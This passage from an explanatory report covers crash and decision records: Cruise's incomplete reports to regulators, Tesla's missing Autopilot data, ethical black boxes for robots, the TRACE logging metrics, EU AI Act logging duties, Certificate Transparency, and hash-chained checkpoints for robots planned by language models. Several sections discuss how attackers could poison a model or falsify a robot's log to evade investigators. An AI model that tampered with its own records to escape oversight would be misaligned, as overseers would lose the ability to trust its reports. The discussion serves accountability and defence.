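| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
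| Reporters | A clip without the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Cruise did not show it to them |

Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting recalled that Wood had played the full video, though a poor internet connection interrupted it. The DMV said the footage had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer and could not determine which account was right. Cruise had filmed the accident from nine angles but had no reliable record of what it had shown its regulator the next day. Its incident database listed who had opened the file on the accident, but not who had looked at the photographs of a trail of blood on the road.

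The meeting with the city departments suggests that the video, when it played properly, was clear enough to show that the car had started moving again. Two of the Cruise employees there had never seen it, and both noticed this at once. City officials noticed too, and asked for several replays.

Another government agency then passed the information to the DMV. Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco politician, told a Forbes reporter, who asked Cruise about it and got no answer. Forbes published the story on 6 October. A Cruise engineer had predicted something like this, pointing out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing its earlier footage with a bystander's video of where it ended up. An omission was harder to maintain because several audiences had seen the record.

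### Suspension, recall and penalties

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA ended with the robotaxi hitting the woman and, like its briefings, omitted that the car then dragged her. The rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left both reports largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first and was not told of any updates before the second. The third report, which Cruise filed on 3 November after GM had pressed for it, added that the car had pulled her forward.

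The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the car's behaviour dangerous and said Cruise's silence had made it harder to judge the safety of the other cars. Cruise paused driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said its update would have kept the car still on 2 October.

The penalties were small for a company of this size. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Two months later, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting a company while it meets their conditions.

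That admission is hard to reconcile with the report Cruise had commissioned. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise resolved a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

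Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote-assistance staff saw that evening. An earlier internal interview had recorded one of them as saying that you could "see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel learned of this only after Cruise had made large job cuts, and never managed to interview the person.

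Exponent had a similar limitation. It inspected the car but relied on data from Cruise, which it said it could not guarantee were accurate or complete. The finding about the side collision is still believable, partly because it reflected so badly on Cruise. A finding that cleared Cruise would have needed more outside support.

### The missing data from Key Largo

Tesla's dispute was over whether a crash record existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

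Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and sought the data and video the car had recorded just before the crash. Tesla said it did not have them. The Associated Press reported after the trial that the plaintiffs had hired a forensic data expert, who found the evidence. Tesla then said it had made an honest mistake. According to the Washington Post, the expert recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash.

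In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Nobody can say how much the missing data affected the result. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that trust in the company came up several times at the trial, but the plaintiffs' lawyer also argued that the name Autopilot was misleading.

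Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court, where it is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to any duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million.

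The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because a physical machine had survived the crash. A customer of a language model has no such machine to examine, since the model runs in its developer's data centre. A body can give an investigator this advantage, though using it here took a lawsuit, a specialist and several years. An outside party with a list of the files Tesla's cars had uploaded could have settled the question much sooner.

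The same kind of access weakens security, because a thief can also take a car's computer apart, as researchers did with Unitree's robots. If Tesla had encrypted the crash data so that only its own staff could read them, it would have kept out both the thief and the plaintiffs' expert. As with home robots, giving an independent body a second key would let someone outside the company read the data without opening them to thieves.

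### What companies must report to the US government

Tesla had no standing duty to report the Key Largo crash to NHTSA as an Autopilot crash, because the agency did not order companies to file such reports until 2021. The current version of that order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, and NHTSA still treated it as the version in force in a 2026 filing. The order applies to named companies and covers both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

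A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. It has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a self-driving car needed a tow truck. In 2023, Cruise had one day to file its first report. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into monthly reports. A news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, so the company cannot wait until it has verified what happened. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

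Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential:

- the name or version of the automation system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for;
- the narrative, which is the written description of the crash.

Companies have to mark the exact words in the crash narrative that they want to withhold and justify the request, and NHTSA can refuse. NHTSA says it intends to publish everything else, since the police and existing crash databases already make most information of this kind public.

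Researchers can learn from the rest of the report whether the system was on, how severe the alleged injuries were, what the car was doing beforehand, where it was damaged and whether its airbags opened. They can use this to look for patterns, such as one company's cars often being hit while stationary. But the order requires companies to report crashes and not how far their cars drive, so a company with more reports may simply have more cars on the road. The older data also contain errors. NHTSA says companies sometimes reported driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse, and that it is working with them on corrections.

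These public fields might have looked much the same whether the robotaxi in San Francisco stayed still after hitting the pedestrian or dragged her for 20 feet. The difference would appear in the narrative, which a company can ask to withhold from the public. NHTSA would still see the full text, so a redaction does not hide the event from the regulator, but an omission does. Cruise's first two reports omitted the dragging without redacting anything. The narrative is the company's own summary, and the order does not require the company to attach the underlying log.

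US policy has since moved both towards and away from transparency. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for self-driving cars that had transparency as one of its aims, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives" and mandatory safety management systems, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Duffy also wanted to lift limits on how many self-driving cars companies can deploy.

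### Would a crash record reveal an attack?

The Cruise case is direct evidence that records help safety. Engineers used the car's log to find a specific misjudgement and wrote an update to correct it. Neither this case nor Tesla's shows that records help security, because both crashes were accidents rather than attacks.

Parts of Cruise's log would probably have helped expose an attack if there had been one. Exponent traced the car's last movement to the order to pull over, and that order to the car mistaking the crash for a side collision. If a hijacker had driven the car forward by remote control, investigators might have found no such decision behind the movement.

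The error in the map would have been harder to interpret. The log could show that the edge of the lane had the wrong label and that this contributed to the dragging, but the car would have recorded the same thing if an attacker had changed the label. To tell sabotage from a clerical mistake, an investigator would need information from the company's computers about who had edited the map and when. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, but its task was to find the technical cause of an accident, and a search for an intruder would have had to cover more.

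An intruder who took control of a car might also alter its recording. Quinn Emanuel did not accuse Cruise's employees of doing that, although they left the dragging out of their accounts. A detailed log that had been altered could mislead investigators more than a missing one. Designers of purpose-built recorders for robots have to deal with tampering.

The closest evidence is still the simulated drone crashes that FIRA traced to a poisoned model. That result makes it plausible that crash records would reveal some attacks, but it cannot replace a real case in which a crash record revealed one.

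The published analysis showed attackers how a collision could make a Cruise car pull forward when it should have stayed still. By then, Cruise had stopped its driverless service and developed a fix, so the information was of little use. Publishing it on 3 October would have been riskier because the fleet was still on the road. Cruise could have told the regulators that day with much less risk, and they had the power to take the cars off the road.

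NHTSA might not learn of an attack through its reporting order, because the duty to report depends on a crash's effects, not its cause. In July 2026 the agency warned developers that driverless cars had been blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes. If a car does either without touching anything, the order does not require a report. If a company discovers a hack of its fleet before any car crashes, the order does not require it to report that either.

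## Flight recorders for robots

Investigators of the Cruise and Tesla crashes had to rely on data from systems the companies had designed for their own use. Aircraft, by contrast, carry a recorder designed for accident investigators. The researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They call it "ethical" because they think it would be unethical to run a robot without one.

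The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed, what its software decided and what its motors did. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what it would keep for Pepper, a humanoid with 25 sensors and 20 motors: samples of camera images and sound, touches on the robot's screen, joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection and location. Ideally it would keep both the raw audio of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator could check whether the command was recognised correctly.

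*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that a record of a robot's internal states just before an accident would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, but optimistic for one that runs on a neural network, whose internal states are many numbers that are hard to interpret. The paper leaves open what to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect the privacy of the people recorded.

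Like the aircraft and car recorders it is modeled on, the ethical black box has limited storage and overwrites its oldest data. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. This works for a crash, because people notice it at once and can secure the recorder, but it works badly when an attacker is patient. If an intruder changes a robot's software on Monday and the robot hurts someone on Thursday, a 25-hour recorder will already have overwritten the data from the intrusion.

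Winfield's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017) names five groups that need different information, and not all of them would see the log. The user of a care robot should be able to ask why it did something and get an answer they can understand. Certifiers need technical details and test results, and the public needs a general account of how such machines work. Accident investigators get the detailed logs, while lawyers and expert witnesses need enough information to give evidence. A burglar, as a member of the public, would learn how care robots work in general but not what any particular robot had recorded.

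### The 2022 draft standard

Winfield's team built trial recorders for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, then wrote a specification for recorders in robots designed to interact with people. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents the specification as a first draft for comment.

The log begins with an entry that identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person to contact. Another entry gives the number of records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest hold operating data. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs its battery level, the angles of its two wheels, eight infrared readings, its Wi-Fi signal strength and a decision code, 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected". Each maker chooses its own codes, so an investigator needs the maker's list to read them.

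Separate fields record the position the software ordered a motor to take and the position the motor reached. A difference between the two could point to a mechanical fault or a push from outside. But every field in the operating data is optional except bookkeeping such as times and a checksum, so a maker could follow the draft without recording any decisions.

By default, the recorder would sample motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. That may be enough for a slow robot in a care home, but the recorder would probably have missed the moment Cruise's robotaxi stopped, which lasted less than a tenth of a second.

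The draft defines the black box as a system for "securely recording" data but includes few security measures. It covers only software and leaves others to specify the hardware, which under the 2020 framework was meant to survive accidents. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Someone who broke into the recorder therefore could not use it to steer the robot, but an attacker who controls the robot can send the recorder false readings.

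The checksum on each entry is non-cryptographic. As with Alice's message to Bob, it detects accidental damage, but anyone who rewrites an entry can compute a new checksum for it. Each checksum also covers only its own entry, so it cannot detect missing or out-of-order entries. In the draft's sample log, entry 13 is timestamped about eleven seconds before entry 12, presumably because of a typing error, which the checksums would not have caught.

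*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a more independent recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. The recorder is a small separate computer, designed to have its own power supply, that logs the robot's internal messages without interfering with them. When the robot finishes a mission and returns to its charging station, the system copies the data to a central server, so an attacker who wiped the robot after that would not destroy the evidence. But the server would hold the records of every robot in the hospital, and someone who gained unauthorized access to it, as happened with the server for DJI's vacuums, could expose them all.

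### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Winfield's team staged accidents with volunteers to test the recorder and the investigation process together. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one staged in Bristol in February 2024. The robot was a wearable frame with elbow motors that help the wearer lift.

One volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton. Others played a second supervisor, a manager, a paramedic and Paul's co-worker Mike. A member of the research team played the manufacturer's expert. Only Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own parts and improvised their lines, so that they would see the events for the first time. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed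 everyone and then read the log.

In the story, Paul and Mike scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and he loses consciousness. The organisers had planned for the exoskeleton to lose power, and they disconnected it when Paul was not moving a box.

The recorder sent 12 values to a laptop once a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the signals that activated the elbow motors, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A real fault on the day kept the muscle-sensor data from reaching the log.

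| Question | What witnesses claimed | What the log added | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle | Undecided |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager suspected that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement | All values fell to zero at the time of the fall | Loss of power, with high confidence |

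The log was most useful on the question about the box. Without it, the investigators would have had to choose between the account of an injured man with a patchy memory and that of a manager with an obvious interest in blaming him. The log allowed them to recommend a safeguard to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load when its power fails. They also recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

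The evidence about the scuffle was weaker than the table may suggest, even apart from the missing sensor data. A recorder that samples once a second can miss much of a quick shove. This one also measured only the elbows, so Paul could have pushed with his shoulder or his body weight without the recorder detecting it.

Winfield and colleagues call the row of zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. But in the same paper they recommend that future recorders log a regular "heartbeat" to show that the robot is working, because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The organisers knew that the investigators' conclusion was right, but the log alone could not establish it. The paramedic's account helped, because in the script he found the exoskeleton too stiff to move Paul's arm. The 12 values also could not show why the power had failed, since a loose cable, an empty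 battery or sabotage would all have produced the same zeros.

The trial was run only once, and no one investigated the same accident without the log, so it does not show how much the log improved the result. The investigation was also not fully independent, because its leader, Carl Macrae, had co-written the team's 2020 framework.

Their complaints may be the most useful result. They found the log hard to understand, had no exoskeleton expert on their team, and wanted a tool that could plot or play back the data. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

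### How aviation gets people to talk

Witnesses may know things that no recorder stores, and may have reasons to keep quiet. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this in the 2020 framework with an invented case about Rose, an elderly woman who falls in her kitchen while reaching for a high cupboard. Her care robot fails to call for help. Its log contains faulty sensor data and shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links her home devices and had asked aloud for help with the problem. The likely explanation comes from a cleaner, who had already told the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant.

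If the cleaner had expected to lose her job, she might not have mentioned the disinfectant. The investigators in the story do not stop at her mistake, or at Rose's failure to wear her alarm bracelet. They recommend a backup connection for the robot and an automatic alert to an engineer when the Wi-Fi fails. (They do not consider that somebody might have jammed the Wi-Fi on purpose, which could have left much the same entries in the log.)

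According to Winfield and colleagues, aviation encourages candour by keeping safety investigations separate from blame. National agencies investigate major accidents, and the information they collect may serve only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against organisations. Similarly, airlines' internal safety teams work separately from the managers who run the flights, and what staff tell those teams usually stays out of disciplinary proceedings. Cruise's employees had no such protection when they described the robotaxi's crash to agencies that could suspend the company's permits, though it would not have excused a false report.

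Robots have no equivalent of an air accident agency, and until governments set up investigation branches for them, an injured person may have nobody to call except the manufacturer. The 2020 framework proposes a team with an independent lead investigator and independent experts on robot technology and on how people interact with robots. A senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer would join them. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the team needs the manufacturer's help because it supplies the log and knows how to read it.

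The proposal for an ethical black box partly conflicts with aviation's rule. Winfield and Jirotka present the recorder as essential to establishing accountability and responsibility, and Winfield's list of audiences includes lawyers. An Oxford Robotics Institute project on black boxes for self-driving cars likewise expects one device to support both a no-blame safety culture and legal investigations. A company that expects its log to be used against it in court has a reason to record less, and the 2022 draft would let it leave out almost everything.

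One way around this is to treat witness statements and machine logs differently. A witness who fears punishment can stay silent, so it makes sense to restrict how others use witness statements. Fear of punishment doesn't affect a robot's motor data, and if regulators specify what the recorder must store, the company cannot leave data out of the log to protect itself. Courts could then see the log while the interviews stayed confidential. Without such access, the families in the Tesla case would have had a much weaker claim.

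Restricting the release of evidence also harms security less than it might seem. Other manufacturers can act on a recommendation to fit a backup connection without seeing the floor plan of Rose's flat, and an attacker learns little from the recommendation.

### TRACE and its record of every decision

The ethical black box stores a decision as a code with an optional reason. TRACE, the framework behind Temel's simulated warehouse robot, records much more. It splits each decision into four layers, each of which adds to a time-stamped record that the robot writes ten times a second.

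| Layer | What it does | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic perception | Identifies objects from sensor data | Each object's type, position and confidence scores, and how much each sensor contributed |
| Belief reasoning | Infers what the sensors cannot observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked | A graph that links each belief to its evidence, with probabilities |
| Action synthesis | Chooses what to do | The command, the alternatives, the reason, and what would have changed the choice |
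| Execution verification | Compares the intended movement with the actual one | The difference between them, and any warnings |

When the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, the record traced the decision through six steps. A laser scan produced a cluster of points, and the software classified it as a pedestrian, estimated the distance, calculated a collision risk of 0.70 and stopped the robot. The record also showed that the robot would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator who thought the stop was wrong could look for the step where the error occurred.

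Temel scores the records with three metrics. Evidence traceability (ET) is the share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading:

ET = factors with a documented link to sensor evidence / all factors in the decision

If the decision to stop depended on distance and collision risk, and the log had lost the link to the risk, ET would be 50%.

Temporal continuity (TC) measures how much of a period, from t₁ to t₂, the log covers:

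TC = 1 − (total length of gaps) / (t₂ − t₁)

Half a second of missing records in 50 seconds gives 1 − 0.5/50, or 99%.

Decision reconstructability (DR) is all or nothing. Each bracket below equals 1 if the log contains the item and 0 if it doesn't:

DR = [action] × [alternatives] × [reason]

A record that omits the reason therefore scores 0, even if it is otherwise complete. The overall DR is the percentage of decisions that score 1.

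### What the simulation measured

Temel ran 100 decisions in each of five situations, from a clear path to a forklift on a collision course. At ten decisions a second, 500 decisions take 50 seconds of operation. The published scores are high, but some are inconsistent with other figures in the paper.

| Metric | Published score | Published number of failures | Average of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
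| Evidence traceability | 98.6% | 7 of 500 (1.4%) | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | 99.0% | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 99.8% |
| Decision reconstructability | 98.1% | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | 98.1% |

If 23 of 500 records failed, decision reconstructability was 95.4%. A score of 98.1% would mean about nine or ten failures. The score of 96.6% for the clear path is also impossible, because 100 decisions that each score 0 or 1 can only give a whole percentage.

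Temel programmed the simulation to cut short 2% of the reasons and to make the calculation of "what would have changed the choice" time out in 2.5% of cases. Together, these faults should spoil about 22 records in 500, close to the 23 failures reported. The formula for DR does not require that calculation, though, and the shortened reasons alone would give a score of about 98%, which may explain the published figure. In either case, the result mostly reflects the fault rates Temel chose and is little evidence of how often a real robot would lose part of its record.

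Temel also compares TRACE with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Temel did not run these methods, but estimated their traceability at between 25% and 35% based on what they are designed to do. The low scores are unsurprising, because these methods explain single predictions and do not keep a log. Comparing TRACE with an ordinary robot log, or with a recorder that follows the 2022 draft, would have been more informative.

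A more basic weakness is that the metrics check whether a record has the right parts, not whether they are true. An intruder who changed the worker's distance from 1.5 to 2.5 metres throughout the record would leave all three scores at 100%. A record can also be wrong without tampering. If the neural network had mistaken a coat stand for a worker, TRACE would still have logged a complete chain from the scan to the stop. The record would show the network's label, "pedestrian", but not the reason for it, which an investigator would need if someone had poisoned the training data.

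Temel acknowledges that the metrics do not show whether investigators would find the records useful. The investigators in Bristol struggled with a log of 12 values a second, so they would probably need good software to make sense of TRACE's graphs. Producing the records seems to take little computing time. Each took about 0.12 milliseconds in simulation, roughly 0.1% of the time between decisions (the paper gives 1%), although a real robot's computer may be slower.

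### How much storage the records need

A TRACE record takes up 2 to 5 kilobytes. Over longer periods and larger fleets this adds up:

| Period and number of robots | Storage |
|---|---|
| One robot for a second (10 records) | 20–50 kilobytes |
| One robot for a day | 1.7–4.3 gigabytes |
| One robot for six months (183 days) | 316–791 gigabytes |
| 100,000 robots for six months | 32–79 petabytes |

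Temel's estimate of more than 30 petabytes for such a fleet is therefore the low end of the range. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so it would be very expensive for a company to keep everything on its own servers. But one robot's six-month record would fit on a one-terabyte drive, so storing it on the robot is a realistic alternative, despite the risk of losing the only copy.

Camera images would add a lot to these figures. In the sample log of the 2022 draft, one image takes up 307,200 bytes. Storing one every ten seconds would need about 31 kilobytes a second, as much as the whole TRACE record.

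To save space, Temel suggests keeping full records for 24 hours. After that, the company would keep full records only of decisions the system had flagged, and summaries of the rest. Temel projects that compression could reduce 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, but has not tested this at scale. The plan suits accidents better than slow attacks. The system would presumably flag a collision, but the early steps of a slow attack might survive only as summaries.

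### What EU law will require

The six months in Temel's estimate come from the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024). Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, and to monitor its operation. According to a compliance guide from the vendor Flux Point Studios, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, notably on data protection, require otherwise.

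Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, which need not include every decision made ten times a second. Flux Point Studios advises companies to log only what the listed purposes require. On that reading, a manufacturer could comply while storing far less than 32 petabytes, but its log might omit the ordinary moments in which a slow attack takes place.

The law gives authorities access to the logs, but it doesn't give the public access. Under an amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the national market surveillance authority for any information or documentation that the Act requires, if they need it for their work. The authority must get it from the company where necessary. None of these three articles entitles an injured person to see the log.

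The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

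The same regulation also removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the part of the Act where the logging duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those of Articles 12 and 19, to the EU's separate law on machinery, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Temel's paper, published in February 2026, presents TRACE as a way for workplace robots to comply with the AI Act. A manufacturer that sells such a robot as machinery must now wait for the Commission's text to know exactly what to record.

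Older designs may be exempt from the duties for much longer. Under the AI Act, if a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission has not yet decided whether robots under the machinery law will get a similar exemption.

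## Public certificate logs and signed logs for AI agents

A company can keep every log the law requires and still edit those logs before an investigator sees them. People who secure the web had a similar problem with certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. After a serious break-in in 2011, they began publishing a record of the certificates that companies issue. This is probably the clearest case of published records improving security.

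### The DigiNotar breach

When someone opens a bank's website, their browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that contains the site's name and a cryptographic key. Browsers trust a long list of these authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority puts everyone at risk.

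In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. DigiNotar revoked some of them but kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). It missed one for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to impersonate Google to about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach. The breach became public in late August because an Iranian trying to log in to Gmail saw a warning and posted about it in an online forum.

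DigiNotar could not have given a full account of the damage. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that parts of the logs on some DigiNotar servers were missing, so the company did not know which certificates it had issued. Google did not know about the false certificate, because the attackers showed it only to the people they were deceiving. DigiNotar kept the breach secret for a few weeks, which protected its reputation but let the attackers intercept Gmail traffic during that time.

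### How a public log works

Certificate Transparency began at Google in response to that breach. Laurie (2013) set out the technical design in *Certificate Transparency*. Several independent organisations run public logs of certificates, and many browsers refuse a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates in the site's name and report any that the owner did not order. Chrome applied the rule to one premium type of certificate in January 2015. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after April 2018, according to Cloudflare (2018), an internet infrastructure company.

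The security blog Educated Guesswork explains that public certificate logs are meant to detect wrongly issued certificates, not prevent them. An attacker who controls a certificate authority can still issue one, but browsers that require logging will reject it unless the attacker also sends it to the logs, where the domain's owner can see it.

Attackers gain little from the logs, because a website already shows its certificate to every visitor. They do get a searchable list of server names, including some that a company may not have advertised. Defenders get a list of the certificates that other people have issued in their name, which they had no other way of obtaining.

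The organisation that runs a log could also cheat, for example by deleting an embarrassing entry, but cryptography makes that detectable. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. Changing even one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers a new entry together with the hash before it:

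L₁ = H(entry 1)

L₂ = H(L₁, entry 2)

L₃ = H(L₂, entry 3)

Changing entry 1 changes L₁, which changes L₂, which changes L₃. Anyone who wrote down L₃ beforehand can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. But a long chain is slow to check, because a browser might have to recompute hundreds of millions of steps to confirm that one certificate is in a chain of a billion.

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with a much shorter proof. For a log with eight entries, the operator builds it as follows:

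1. Hash each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash these in pairs, so that h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄, and so on. This leaves four hashes.
3. Hash those in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash those two to get a single hash, the root, then sign and publish it.

Suppose someone wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The checker hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the checker has confirmed that entry 3 is in the log without seeing the other seven entries.

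Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of sixteen entries needs four hashes, and one for a billion entries needs about thirty, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, thirty hashes total less than a kilobyte. According to the project's website, Certificate Transparency, more than 2.5 billion certificates have been logged since 2013. If a single tree held all of them, a proof would need only 32 hashes.

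The tree also exposes an operator who rewrites old entries. If the log had four entries yesterday, yesterday's root was h₁₂₃₄. To prove that today's eight-entry log still contains those four, the operator only has to supply h₅₆₇₈. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can combine the two hashes and compare the result with today's root. An operator might still show different versions of the log to different people, so those who watch the logs need to compare the roots they receive.

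### Certificates for Google and for 1.1.1.1

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version that an authority sends to the logs before it issues the final one. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), published four days after Symantec issued the pre-certificate, reports that Google found it in the public logs.

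Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec announced another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required the company to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome's developers later proposed to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates (Tune The Web, *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec*).

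Symantec could not find all its mistakes until outsiders checked its account against logs it did not control. It had made these certificates for testing, so the case does not show that the logs stopped an attack.

The logs help only if someone reads them. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. All twelve were in the public logs. Fina revoked several within minutes, but three were still valid when outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, including one that had been valid since May. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* identifies one of the outsiders as the security researcher Youfu Zhang.

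Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice the unauthorized certificates, since it runs a certificate log and a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledges three failures: its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, it had not filtered the alerts well enough to handle their volume, and it had not turned them on for all its domains because of the noise. It also misjudged two private reports before a post on a public mailing list reached the right team.

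Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not verify that the keys were gone. It called the detection lucky because most programs that look up website addresses, unlike browsers, do not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked in any such program that trusted Fina.

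### Chained records for robots and software agents

Designers of recorders for AI systems have borrowed the cryptography. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a checkpoint for robots that take their plans from a language model. The operator signs a mission, such as carrying a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101, and the checkpoint compares every action the model proposes with that mission. It adds each decision to a hash chain:

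Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, mission, i, action, state, time, decision, evidence)

Here *i* is the entry's number. The decision is to accept the action, reject it or ask for further approval. The evidence is a hash of details such as the reason for the decision and the sources of the information the decision was based on.

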